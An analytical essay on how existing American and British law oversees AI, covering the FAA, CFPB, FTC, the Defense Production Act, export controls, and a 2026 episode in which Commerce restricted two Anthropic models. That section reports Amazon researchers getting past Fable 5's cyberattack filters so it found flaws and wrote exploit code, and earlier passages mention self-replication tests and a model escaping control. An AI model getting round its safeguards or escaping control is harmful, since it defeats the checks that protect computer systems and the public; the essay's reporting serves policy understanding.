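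Aviation regulators have much greater control. Manufacturers need the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to certify their aircraft designs, and the agency also licenses pilots and runs air traffic control. In a 2024 case study, researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) found that these powers were generally enough to oversee AI on board aircraft and in control towers, but that the FAA would have to update the rules and methods it uses to exercise them.

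One process that needs updating is software assurance, which means showing that a program is safe to fly. Under the standard that the FAA normally accepts, engineers connect each piece of code to a written requirement and show that they have tested it. A neural network's behaviour depends on a huge number of values set automatically during training, and engineers cannot connect each of them to a requirement. The FAA can refuse to certify such a system, but it does not yet have a settled way to decide when to approve one.

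CSET found further gaps in testing, pilot licensing, staff training and cybersecurity. It also expected every agency to be short of people who understand AI and of reliable tests of whether a system is safe. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI tried to address both shortages, but President Trump rescinded it in January 2025.

CSET concluded that existing authority is the best starting point for regulating AI in nearly every sector, at least in the near term. Its evidence for the FAA is convincing, but aviation is an unusually favourable case because few other agencies can keep a product out of service until they approve it. Some of the gaps CSET found would be much more serious at an agency that acts only after a complaint.

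### Lending, hiring and false advertising

Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that refuses a credit application must tell the applicant the specific main reasons or explain how to get them. These adverse-action notices help people correct mistakes and notice discrimination.

In a 2022 circular, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) said that a lender's notice refusing credit must give the reasons even if the lender's algorithm is too complex to explain. ICLE objects that neural networks do not produce reasons in the usual sense, so lenders must give up more accurate models or pay for tools that reconstruct an explanation afterwards. It adds that these explanations do not directly ensure that similarly qualified groups are approved at similar rates. But equal treatment of groups is only one purpose of the notice. An applicant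 refused credit because of a wrong income figure needs to know that her income was the problem, however accurate the model is on average.

In April 2023 the CFPB, the FTC, the Justice Department and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces laws against discrimination at work, jointly stated that "existing legal authorities apply to the use of automated systems" as they do to other practices. The statement created no new duties, but the agencies warned companies that handing a decision to software would not exempt them from discrimination or consumer-protection laws. Ten agencies signed a similar statement a year later.

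The FTC has brought the most varied cases. In 2023 it accused the pharmacy chain Rite Aid of using facial recognition that wrongly identified customers as shoplifters, and banned the company from using the technology in its shops for five years. That case relied on unfairness, while most of the others concern deception. DoNotPay advertised a "robot lawyer" without testing whether it performed as well as a human one, and paid $193,000. Workado claimed its software recognised AI-written text with 98 per cent accuracy, but the FTC put the figure at 53 per cent on general text.

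The FTC can also study a market before it accuses anyone, because Section 6(b) of its statute lets it order companies to answer questions. In September 2025 it sent orders about companion chatbots to seven companies, including Alphabet, Meta, OpenAI and Character.AI. It asked how they test for harm to children and teenagers, how they make money from users' attention and what they tell parents. The FTC can use these orders to obtain a developer's internal records without evidence of a violation, but it needs a separate case to make the company change anything.

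The agencies' approach changed after the Trump administration took office in January 2025.

| Agency | Measure | What happened in 2025–2026 |
|---|---|---|
| FDA | Clearance of AI devices | Kept, but in January 2026 the agency relaxed its guidance on software that advises doctors |
| FDA | Planned-change approvals | Kept and reissued |
| NHTSA | Crash reports | Kept, but companies now have five days instead of one to report serious crashes, and need not report some minor ones involving driver assistance |
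| CFPB | Adverse-action notices | Duty kept in the statute and Regulation B |
| EEOC | Guidance on AI in hiring | Removed from its website in January 2025 |
| FTC | Cases about false AI claims | Continued |
| FTC | Order against Rytr, an AI writing service | Set aside in December 2025 |

Duties in statutes or binding rules lasted best. Employers must still obey the discrimination laws that the EEOC's withdrawn guidance explained. But officials can change which cases they pursue. In April 2025 Trump told agencies to give low priority to cases about "disparate impact", where a practice that looks neutral harms one group more than another. Such cases matter particularly for AI, because a model can produce unequal results without anyone intending them.

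The Rytr order went further up the supply chain than the others in the table. Rytr sold a tool that could write detailed product reviews from a few words, and the FTC argued in 2024 that this gave customers the means to deceive people. It did not claim that Rytr had posted false reviews itself. When the FTC set the order aside, it said that the complaint had not shown a violation and that the order burdened innovation. There is a reasonable case for that decision, since people can misuse almost any writing tool. But it also showed that the FTC now gives little support to holding the maker of a general tool responsible for what its customers do.

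### Britain relies on its regulators

The British government adopted as general policy what American agencies were doing case by case. In a March 2023 white paper, it asked existing regulators to apply five principles, including safety, fairness and transparency, within their own sectors. The Information Commissioner would deal with personal data, the Financial Conduct Authority with banks, and the medicines regulator with medical software. The principles had no statutory force, and the government declined to create an AI regulator or a new AI law. In February 2024 it offered the regulators £10 million to build their expertise and asked the main ones to publish their plans.

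The Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI, commissioned a law firm, AWO, to test whether existing law would protect people affected by AI. The lawyers examined hypothetical cases in areas such as employment, lending and welfare benefits. They found that people often had legal rights but would struggle to use them, because they might not know that AI had affected a decision and could not easily afford to go to court. Regulators often lacked the money or the powers to act for them. In its July 2023 report, the Institute added that parts of the economy, including recruitment and much of education, had no regulator with full responsibility for them.

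These findings came from legal analysis of hypothetical cases, so they don't measure how often people suffer such harm. They do reveal a weakness in the white paper's plan. Britain created its regulators at different times for particular industries and problems, but the government had assumed that together they would cover the whole economy.

In January 2026, Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation into the social network X after people used Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to make sexual images of real people without their consent. Many of the images appeared on X, which the Online Safety Act of 2023 covers because its users share content with each other. Ofcom said it could not investigate the creation of such images on Grok's separate app, because the Act does not cover every chatbot. Its power to investigate the same model's images therefore apparently depended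 on which service people used. In February, ministers said they would extend the law to all chatbots.

In finance, the difficulty is instead that the government has not used a power it already has. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised the financial authorities for a "wait-and-see" approach to AI. British law lets the Treasury designate important suppliers to the financial system, which brings them under direct supervision even if they are not financial firms. The Treasury could use this power on a cloud company or an AI developer on which many banks depend, but more than a year after the scheme began, it had not designated anyone.

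In its 2024 response to comments on the white paper, the government accepted that existing law often makes the company using a general-purpose model responsible, even if the developer is better placed to fix a fault. Before winning the election that July, the Labour Party promised binding rules for the developers of the most powerful models, but the new government had not introduced a bill by early 2026.

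### From a developer's mistake to a refused loan

A hypothetical American case shows why sector law is hard to apply to developers. Suppose a company trains a general-purpose model that tends to miss some of the income of people with several part-time jobs.

1. **Training.** The developer does not notice the fault. It has not lent anyone money or offered a financial product, so no financial regulator has a reason to examine the model.
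2. **Sale to a software firm.** The firm uses the model in a tool that reads payslips for lenders. The FTC could act if the developer had lied about the model's accuracy, but the developer made no promise about payslips and told customers to check the results.
3. **Use by a lender.** A nurse with two jobs applies for a loan. The tool counts one salary, and the lender refuses her. The law now applies, and the lender must tell her why, normally within 30 days of receiving her completed application.
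4. **Complaint.** She learns that her income was supposedly too low, and she sends both payslips. The lender corrects its decision. If enough people complain, a regulator may examine the lender, and in some cases the software firm as its supplier.
5. **Repair.** The lender adds a human check or buys a different tool. Nothing in the lending rules requires anyone to tell the developer, or requires the developer to correct the model.

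A landlord and a benefits office may meanwhile each be using a different product built on the same model. The housing regulator would see a housing complaint and the benefits regulator a benefits complaint, and neither would have any particular reason to connect its complaint to the loan. Each regulator might fix the problem in its own sector while the developer kept selling the faulty model to new customers.

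Sector law usually applies to the deployer, the business or public body that uses an AI system, because the deployer makes the loan, treats the patient or hires the worker. This creates the developer–deployer problem, because the developer may have the only staff who can find the fault but is often two contracts away from the event that makes the law apply.

Existing law can still reach some AI developers. Federal bank regulators can examine some companies that provide services to banks, and the CFPB has powers over certain suppliers of financial firms. A developer that sells a chatbot directly to the public is also a deployer, so the FTC could question OpenAI about AI companions. But these powers apply only when a bank, a consumer or someone else the statute protects is involved, so they do not cover a model that a developer uses only for its own research. Such a model could still harm outsiders,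 for example by breaking into another company's computers.

### The case for regulating use

Many economists and officials would argue that regulators should wait until a model is put to a particular use, because that is when harm occurs and people can measure it. The same model can suggest a recipe or a dose of insulin. A rule strict enough for insulin doses would be needlessly strict for recipes, and the developer cannot foresee everything its customers will do. A hospital or a bank knows its own risks better than the developer does, and its regulator has often spent decades studying them.

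Sector law can also influence developers indirectly. A lender that has to explain its decisions will look for a model that helps it explain them, and may demand guarantees or compensation from its supplier. If enough lenders do the same, the developer has a commercial reason to fix faults in its models. This works best when customers can detect a problem and switch to a competitor, which is harder when a few developers supply most of the market or when a fault is too rare for any one customer to notice.

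ICLE also argues that a regulator who writes detailed rules early may forbid useful products and miss the real dangers, and that such rules are hard to repeal. In its view, the government can keep the option of writing better rules later by enforcing general laws on fraud, discrimination and product safety while it gathers evidence. According to Curi, Kupor made a similar point about the White House task force when he warned against basing a fixed regulatory scheme on today's knowledge. He and other officials also think outside audits and reports to company boards would discipline developers through securities law. That could work where a company misleads its investors, but securities law does not protect other people from a risk that the company describes accurately.

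ICLE goes further and proposes that Congress bar states from regulating how companies design and train models. States could still enforce their general laws against harmful uses. Federal sector law seldom covers design and training, so that stage would have few binding rules unless Congress wrote some.

Waiting for evidence makes sense for faults like the one in the loan example, because the harm appears one case at a time, the applicant can complain, and the lender can reverse its decision. The case for waiting is weaker where the first failure could be very large, or where only the developer would know about it. Waiting also requires someone to collect the evidence. NHTSA can learn from crashes because it ordered companies to report them, but nobody has to tell the CFPB or the EEOC each time an AI system makes a mistake.

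ICLE cites commercial spaceflight as a precedent for waiting. In 2004 Congress barred the FAA from writing most rules to protect space passengers until the industry had more experience. ICLE credits this restraint with helping the industry grow, and the FAA did gain years of flight data. But Congress has extended the ban several times, most recently in 2024 until January 2028, which suggests that a temporary pause can be hard to end once an industry has grown up under it.

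The 2004 law also treated passengers differently from the public. Passengers could accept the danger after the company had described it to them in writing. People on the ground had not agreed to it, so a company still needed an FAA licence to launch, and the agency could refuse one to protect the public. American sector regulators issue no equivalent licence for training a general-purpose model or for running one inside the company that made it.

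## Defence and emergency statutes are applied to frontier models, 2023–2025

Sector law seldom applies to a model that its developer has not yet sold. From October 2023, the Biden administration tried to oversee such models with national-security statutes, which apply to companies directly. The Defense Production Act lets the government demand information from any person or firm. Emergency economic powers cover most dealings with foreigners, and export controls cover software and data as well as goods. The government can use these laws in any industry, even if no product is on the market and no customer has been injured.

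Each statute was written to supply the military, punish foreign adversaries or keep technology from rivals, so an official who wanted to know whether a model was safe had to connect the question to one of those purposes. The administration issued or proposed four measures on this basis, and none was in operation by the summer of 2025.

### The reporting duty in Executive Order 14110

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War. Three of its original seven titles remain in force. Title I lets the president make companies put government contracts first, and Title III pays for new production capacity. Title VII contains definitions and grants other powers. Its section 705 lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". The Commerce Department had mostly used section 705 to survey industries that supply the military.

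President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. It told Commerce to use the Act on developers of "dual-use foundation models", meaning general-purpose models that could pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Under the order's text in the Federal Register (2023), these companies had to report on an ongoing basis about:

- training they were doing or planning, and how they protected it from attack
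- who held the model's weights (the numbers, set during training, that determine its output) and how they guarded them
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for a model's flaws and dangerous abilities

Until Commerce wrote its own technical definition, the reporting duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners also had to report computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second. At full speed, a cluster of that size would reach the general threshold in about twelve days and the biological one in about 17 minutes. Real training takes longer because chips rarely run at their theoretical maximum.

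The order prioritized results from tests of whether a model could help with biological weapons, find and exploit software flaws, influence events, or copy or spread itself. The last of these bears directly on loss of control, which sector regulators had no reason to ask about. But the interim duty covered only tests that a company had already run, so a developer that had never tested for self-replication had no result to report.

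On January 26, 2024, Commerce sent a compulsory survey to the companies it had identified. It published almost nothing about the questions or the answers.

### From the industrial base to safety tests

On September 11, 2024, Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed a rule that would replace the single survey with quarterly reports. A company planning a large training run for August would have had to notify BIS by April 15, because each notice would have covered the next six months. BIS would then have sent questions, and the company would have had 30 days to answer. After its last large run or cluster purchase, it would have had to confirm for seven more quarters that it had nothing new to report. BIS expected the rule to cover zero to 15 companies and to take them 5,000 hours a year in total.

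BIS also had to explain why a survey of the defence industry should ask about safety. In the proposal, published in the Federal Register (2024), it gave four reasons:

1. **Supply.** Makers of military equipment already use AI and will need the most capable models to stay competitive. The government has to know who is building such models in order to make sure they are available.
2. **Reliability.** A model that behaves unpredictably in military equipment could kill people, so the government needs to see how developers have tested it.
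3. **Security.** An enemy could disable or manipulate a poorly protected model, so the government needs to know how developers protect theirs.
4. **Misuse.** Hostile states or terrorists could use a model to develop weapons, so the government needs to know about dangerous capabilities and prepare the defence industry for them.

The first three reasons concern models as military supplies, and any careful buyer would ask the same questions. The fourth reason, which concerns models as a threat, is less closely connected to the industrial base. BIS said the answers would show whether the country needed to invest in countermeasures, but that reasoning would justify questions about almost any dangerous technology.

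All four reasons support only collecting information. Section 705 gives officials strong powers to do that, including inspecting premises and taking sworn testimony, but it does not let them order a company to fix a model, delay its release or meet a safety standard. The answers are also confidential, so a hospital or bank choosing a model would not have seen them.

### Was the Act stretched?

Republican officials, libertarian commentators and some industry groups questioned whether the order was legal. They argued that the Act is about production, not restriction, and that AI was not a national emergency. Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues called these arguments legally dubious in *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (2024), a memorandum from the Institute for Law & AI.

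That seems right about the reporting duty, which did not restrict what a company could build. The Act's definition of "national defense" also includes homeland security and critical infrastructure protection. The language BIS quoted from section 705 does not require an emergency. A bill now before Congress would limit Title I orders to declared emergencies and disasters, a change that would be unnecessary if the whole Act already had that limit.

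The critics' historical argument is stronger. When Congress renewed the Act in 1992, President George H. W. Bush said that using section 705 in peacetime to collect industrial data would "intrude inappropriately" into the lives of American business people. Bullock and colleagues note that the remark has no legal force, but they accept that the order was unusual. It demanded reports indefinitely, whereas earlier surveys recorded an industry's condition at one time. A survey announced in November 2026 is more typical. According to Newsroom America, the Pentagon and BIS will ask about 500 manufacturers what is holding back 3D printing in the defence industry.

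The best reply is the statute's wording, which lets the president demand whatever information is "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion" to administer the Act. This power "includes" industry studies but is not limited to them, and courts still respect such open delegations after *Loper Bright*. The major questions doctrine would also have been hard to invoke against 5,000 hours of paperwork for a few large companies. The reporting duty would probably have survived a challenge, but nobody had sued by July 2024, so the arguments were untested in court.

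A licence built on the same Act would have been much more vulnerable. Bullock and colleagues describe how officials might try to create one under Title I, either by allocating scarce AI chips only to companies that met safety conditions or by ordering other developers to prioritise other work over dangerous models. The memorandum calls this unprecedentedly aggressive. No president has used the allocation power since the Cold War, and during the COVID-19 pandemic the government used Title I to increase production of masks and ventilators. The objection that the Act concerns production would carry real weight against an order meant to stop a company from producing something.

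### Foreign customers of American cloud companies

In the same executive order, Biden used the International Emergency Economic Powers Act to find out who was renting American computing power. The act, which Trump later used for his tariffs, lets a president "investigate, regulate, or prohibit" transactions that involve foreigners. Biden relied on an emergency that President Obama had declared in April 2015 over cyberattacks from abroad.

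Commerce proposed the cloud rule on January 29, 2024. It would have required cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and ensure that foreign resellers did the same. Companies would also have had to report any foreign customer whose purchase could result in a large model useful for cyberattacks. The rule was meant to stop buyers from avoiding export controls on chips by renting the same chips in an American data centre.

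This use of an old statute attracted less opposition than the reporting duty. The threat and the customers were both foreign, and the statute explicitly mentions investigation. The Supreme Court's 2026 tariff ruling would not have affected the rule, which raised no money. But the rule did not apply to an American developer training a model in its own data centre.

Bullock and colleagues think a president might be able to go further and require American developers to pass a safety evaluation before selling AI services abroad. However, the statute exempts "information" and "informational materials", and it is unclear whether model weights would count.

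### Model weights on the export-control list

BIS also administers export controls. Its Commerce Control List contains more than 3,000 items, including software and data, that companies may not send to some or all countries without a licence. BIS can change these controls quickly. After it restricted advanced chips in October 2022, Nvidia designed slightly weaker versions for China. BIS restricted those too in October 2023 and waived the usual 30-day wait. BIS can also act without a general rule by sending a single company an is-informed letter, a notice that the company now needs a licence for a particular item or transaction. It sent one to Nvidia in August 2022.

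In its last days, the Biden administration extended these controls to AI models themselves. BIS released its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, known as the AI Diffusion Rule, on January 13, 2025. The rule sorted countries into three tiers. According to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, most countries faced a cap on advanced chip imports, but could raise it by meeting security standards or reaching an agreement with the US government. China, Russia and other countries under arms embargoes could not import any.

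The rule also created the first American export control on model weights, listed as item 4E091. It covered privately held weights of models that exceeded the 10^26 threshold from the 2023 order. Its main purpose was to keep the most capable models from reaching rival countries.

The rule left out models whose weights anyone can download, because American export regulations generally do not cover published software. An adversary could therefore use one of these models without anyone needing a licence. The Constitution may limit how far BIS can close this gap. In the 1990s courts struck down export rules on publishing encryption software because they restricted speech in advance. Bullock and colleagues think weights may be easier to control than ordinary code, because they determine what a computer does and humans cannot read them.

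Export controls also depend on where a model goes, but a model can be dangerous without leaving the country. If a model escaped its developer's control inside an American data centre, the weights rule would not have given BIS general power to make the developer shut it down.

### How the Institute for Law & AI ranked the statutes

Bullock and colleagues compared these powers with a full system of what they call AI Oversight. Under such a system, the government would track and license the hardware and the creation of frontier models, and license their release. They asked how likely officials were to use each existing law to that end, and deliberately included unlikely uses. They did not estimate the chance that a court would uphold each use, because that would depend too much on the details.

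| Power | Likelihood of use | What helps or limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act | In use; more use reasonably likely | Can compel information, but a licence would be unprecedented |
| Export controls | In use; more use likely | Quick, and cover software, but generally exclude published models |
| Emergency economic powers | In use; may be used further | Broad, but need a foreign connection and exempt "information" |
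| Conditions on federal money | Reasonably likely | Simple to add to contracts, but a company can refuse the money |
| FTC consumer protection | May be used to gather information; unlikely for licensing | Can demand company records, but fits weapons risks poorly |
| Communications Act of 1934, section 606(c) | Unlikely | Lets a president close or seize certain devices in an emergency, perhaps including data centres |
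| Review of foreign investment | Unlikely to be used directly | Needs a foreign investor |
| Atomic Energy Act | Somewhat unlikely without new legislation | Covers nuclear weapons data |
| Copyright and antitrust law | Unlikely to be used directly | Could affect how companies train models or cooperate on safety |
| Laws on biological and chemical weapons and dangerous pathogens | Unlikely | Cover particular weapons and materials |

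The strongest legal authorities either already apply to software or let the government demand information. Federal contracts are also a strong tool, because courts require only a "reasonably close nexus" between a president's conditions and economical, efficient purchasing. A standard contract clause could forbid contractors to release unreviewed advanced models. Conditions on grants are harder for a president to impose alone, because the Constitution gives Congress control of spending.

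The memorandum suggests that the FTC could treat careless AI development as an unfair practice and obtain safety commitments through settlements, as it did with data security. It also suggests that the FTC could pursue a developer that gives others the means to deceive people. This second approach looks weaker now that the FTC has set aside an order based on the same theory against the writing tool Rytr.

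Bullock and colleagues conclude that existing laws are not enough for a robust oversight system, which "would almost certainly require new legislation". They add that a president should not normally create a licensing system for such an important technology without Congress.

The ranking predicted well which laws officials would use next, since BIS extended export controls to model weights six months later. It did not cover how long any measure would last. A president can use the top-ranked powers without a vote in Congress, so the next president could stop using them just as easily.

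### How the four measures ended

| Measure | Date | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting duty in Executive Order 14110 | Signed October 30, 2023 | President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025 |
| Cloud rule | Proposed January 29, 2024 | Not final when Trump revoked the order |
| Quarterly reporting rule | Proposed September 11, 2024 | Not final when Trump revoked the order |
| AI Diffusion Rule | Published January 15, 2025 | Commerce announced its rescission on May 13, 2025, but had not formally repealed it by spring 2026 |

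The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* shows that an order revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, Trump's first day in office. The law firm McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* says instead that a later Trump order, of January 23, revoked the earlier AI policies.

In May 2025, Commerce announced that it was rescinding the Diffusion Rule, two days before companies had to start complying with some of its main requirements. Thompson Hine's *Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) explains that officials had been told not to enforce the rule, but that BIS still had to publish a formal notice. Even so, many summaries treat the rule as having ended that month.

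BIS sent a replacement for the Diffusion Rule to the White House for review on February 26, 2026 and withdrew it on March 13 (Chemical Facility Security News, *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule*, 2026). The draft would have required American approval for AI chip exports to anywhere in the world (Bloomberg Government, *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits*, 2026). A former official told Reuters that the withdrawal probably reflected disagreement within the administration (Freifeld, 2026). The government's regulatory agenda still listed the rule's formal repeal as a future project (BTW Media, *US withdraws proposed rule on AI chip export controls*).

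The control on model weights was therefore suspended in practice but still part of the regulations that spring.

Trump's revocation of the 2023 order left the statutory basis for the reporting duty in place. A 2012 executive order still delegates section 705 authority to Commerce, so the department could send AI developers a new survey without legislation. Trump's June 2026 order on frontier models instead relies on voluntary testing and does not authorise mandatory licensing, according to NHPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026).

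### The Defense Production Act in December 2026

The Defense Production Act was still in force on December 5, 2026, but most of it was due to expire on December 11. It had lapsed from October to November 2025, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense. Congress revived it that November until January 30, 2026. A defence law passed in December 2025 extended it to September 30, 2026 (Congressional Research Service, *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*, 2026). A temporary spending law that Trump signed on September 2 then extended it to December 11 (GovCon Wire, *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*; the extension is in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions*, 2026).

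At the end of November, Congress had not agreed on what would follow that spending law. Trapnell (2026), in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*, reported that lawmakers were discussing another temporary measure lasting until February or March. Adler and Walker had hoped that expiry dates would make Congress reconsider old statutes, but in this case Congress has mostly passed short extensions.

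A more thorough revision, the Defense Production Act Modernization Act, is pending. It would extend the law to September 2031 and add the limits on Title I. A House committee approved it 41 to 0 in April 2026, but no senator had introduced a matching bill by August, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026).

Trump has used the Act too, though mainly to increase production. In October 2026 his administration announced up to $150 million for oil refineries, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026). Grabow complains in *The Defense Production Act* (Cato Institute, 2026) that both parties have turned the Act into a general tool for economic intervention by expanding the meaning of national defence. These uses make Biden's broad reading of "national defense"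 look less unusual. They offer less support for requiring safety reports indefinitely, because a refinery subsidy still funds production.

If the Act lapses again, section 705 will lapse with it. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) lists a few provisions that do not expire. One is section 708, which gives companies a defence against antitrust suits when they act under a voluntary agreement the president has approved. Bullock and colleagues suggest that AI developers could use such agreements to share information about dangerous capabilities or to limit how quickly they scale up training. After a lapse, the government could still approve such an agreement, but it could not use the Act to make a developer answer questions.

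## Export-control and procurement law used against an AI developer, 2026

In June 2026 the Commerce Department sent a letter requiring Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, to get a licence before any foreign national could use its two newest models. Anthropic switched them off for everyone. None of the Biden administration's four measures had stopped anyone from using an AI model. The new controls lasted eighteen days, and no court ruled on them. Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court over another older power, the authority to exclude risky suppliers from government contracts.

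### Four days in June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026, which *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) describes as the same underlying model with different safeguards. The company considers Mythos 5 better than any other model at finding and exploiting software flaws, so it offered that version only to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems. Fable 5 went on general sale with filters that block requests resembling preparation for a cyberattack.

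On Thursday evening Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told senior officials that its researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts had led the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. At least five other companies contacted officials that night or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

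Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A company source told Axios that the government then called at 1 p.m. and gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, citing an unspecified national security threat. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter barred the company from giving foreign nationals anywhere access to either model without a licence and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

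The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. It did not restrict Americans' use of either model. But Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it blocked access for everyone, and Fable 5 was unavailable by about 10 p.m.

### Two accounts of the same day

The next day, David Sacks, a White House technology adviser, wrote that officials had asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to fix the flaw or pull the model, and that they imposed the controls "reluctantly" after he refused (Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*). An official quoted in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) said the model had to stay locked down, perhaps for a few weeks, until the government had strengthened its own defences. Officials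 saw less danger in other companies' models because none exceeded Mythos's abilities.

This was a reasonable worry. Anthropic had warned about Mythos's hacking abilities and kept it from general release, and Fable 5 differed from Mythos 5 only in its safeguards. If someone could get past them, the public had access to a model that Anthropic thought too dangerous to sell openly.

Anthropic disputed the government's evidence. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it wrote that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, which revealed minor flaws that were already known. It later reported that several less capable models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested, including small older ones, could write the same demonstration code. Anthropic also told reporters that the government had explicitly approved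 Fable 5's release (Axios, *They screwed us*, 2026).

Some outside experts agreed with the company. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, said the researchers had asked the kind of questions network defenders ask every day. More than 80 security executives and experts signed a letter asking the government to lift the restrictions.

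Anthropic's tests are good evidence that Amazon's prompts had not exposed anything unusual. But they can't show how far a skilled attacker might have taken the same technique, and the company had a strong commercial reason to read the report narrowly. The government never published its own assessment. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) relays a report that officials suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the bypass. If true, that would have greatly strengthened the government's case, but that report gave no basis for the suspicion, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised it.

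### Partial easing and withdrawal

In another letter on June 26, Lutnick wrote that safeguards were now adequate for "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5. He waived the licence requirement for organisations listed in an annex, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) quotes the terms. Fable 5, the version with the stronger safeguards, remained unavailable. The same day, at the government's request, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners.

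Anthropic meanwhile trained a new filter that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time. The filter also blocks harmless requests from programmers more often. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that tests advanced models, examined the safeguards before and after the change. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agreed that both versions were extraordinarily strong, which makes it harder to identify what the first version lacked.

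Commerce lifted all the controls on June 30, and both models came back on July 1, although Mythos 5 was still only for selected organisations. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman (2026) saw Lutnick's letter and reported that the company had made commitments in return. DW lists them:

- to look for security risks and deal with them before they cause harm
- to work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models
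- to report malicious activity to the government.

Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. The June 12 order had covered two named models, but the commitments extend to models that Anthropic has not yet built. The commitments are not in any regulation, and Anthropic's main reason to keep them is that Commerce could send another letter.

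### The two provisions Lutnick cited

Lutnick used an is-informed letter, the same kind of private notice that stopped Nvidia's chip sales to China in 2022. Commerce usually sends these letters to require a licence for dealings with particular buyers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the tool familiar but its breadth here unprecedented, because the letter covered every foreign national in the world.

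The first provision Lutnick cited was 15 C.F.R. 744.22. BIS, Commerce's export-control bureau, created its restrictions in January 2021 with an interim rule, *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls*. Exporters need a licence if they know an item is meant for military intelligence in certain countries, including China, Russia, Belarus and Venezuela. Paragraph (b) lets BIS notify a company that it needs a licence, even if the company has no such knowledge, when there is an "unacceptable risk" that the item will be used for that purpose. Lutnick wrote that the two models posed that risk, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, but he gave no details.

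The law firm Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave Lutnick some factual basis for his order. Its *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) objects to the order's scope because a rule about named countries had never before been used to require a licence for all foreigners everywhere. The government's best answer is that a company that can't tell its users' nationalities can't contain the risk one country at a time, and Anthropic admitted that it couldn't check. That explains why Lutnick wanted a worldwide order, but it doesn't establish that the regulation allowed one.

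The second provision was 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. It directs Commerce to control certain emerging technologies and allows "interim controls", such as informing a person that an export needs a licence, which is almost exactly what an is-informed letter does. But the controls apply to technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)". That subsection, printed in govinfo's *Requirements to identify and control the export of emerging and foundational technologies*, sets up a process in which Commerce works with the departments of Defense, Energy and State. The process must include a public comment period.

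Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, told a House committee in July that the Anthropic letter had not gone through interagency review and had not needed to (S&P Global, 2026). He may be right about is-informed letters in general. But under this provision, the government would have to show that it had already identified models like Fable 5 through the required process. Nothing public indicates that it had, so the second ground looks weaker than the first.

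### Weights, answers and remote access

Both provisions control exports, and it is unclear whether letting someone use a model counts as an export. Sending an item out of the country does. So does releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States, known as a deemed export, which the regulations treat as an export to that person's country. For example, an American engineer who shows secret chip designs to a Chinese colleague in California needs a licence, as she would if she sent them to China. US citizens and lawful permanent residents do not count as foreign persons.

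Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, separated three things that Commerce might have meant to control.

| What Commerce controls | Who would need a licence | How well export law fits |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Developers whose foreign employees can get at the weights, or who send a copy abroad | Well, because the weights are the technology itself |
| Particular answers, such as code for a cyberattack | A developer whose model gives such an answer to a foreign user | Arguably, if the answer is information needed to develop or use another controlled item |
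| Any use of the model over the internet | A developer with any foreign customers | Poorly, because the customer receives answers and never the model |

A control on the weights would have been the easiest to defend, but it would have done little about the problem Amazon discovered, because Fable 5's weights stayed on servers where ordinary customers could not copy them. It would mainly have shut out Anthropic's foreign researchers, including some who might have helped fix the problem.

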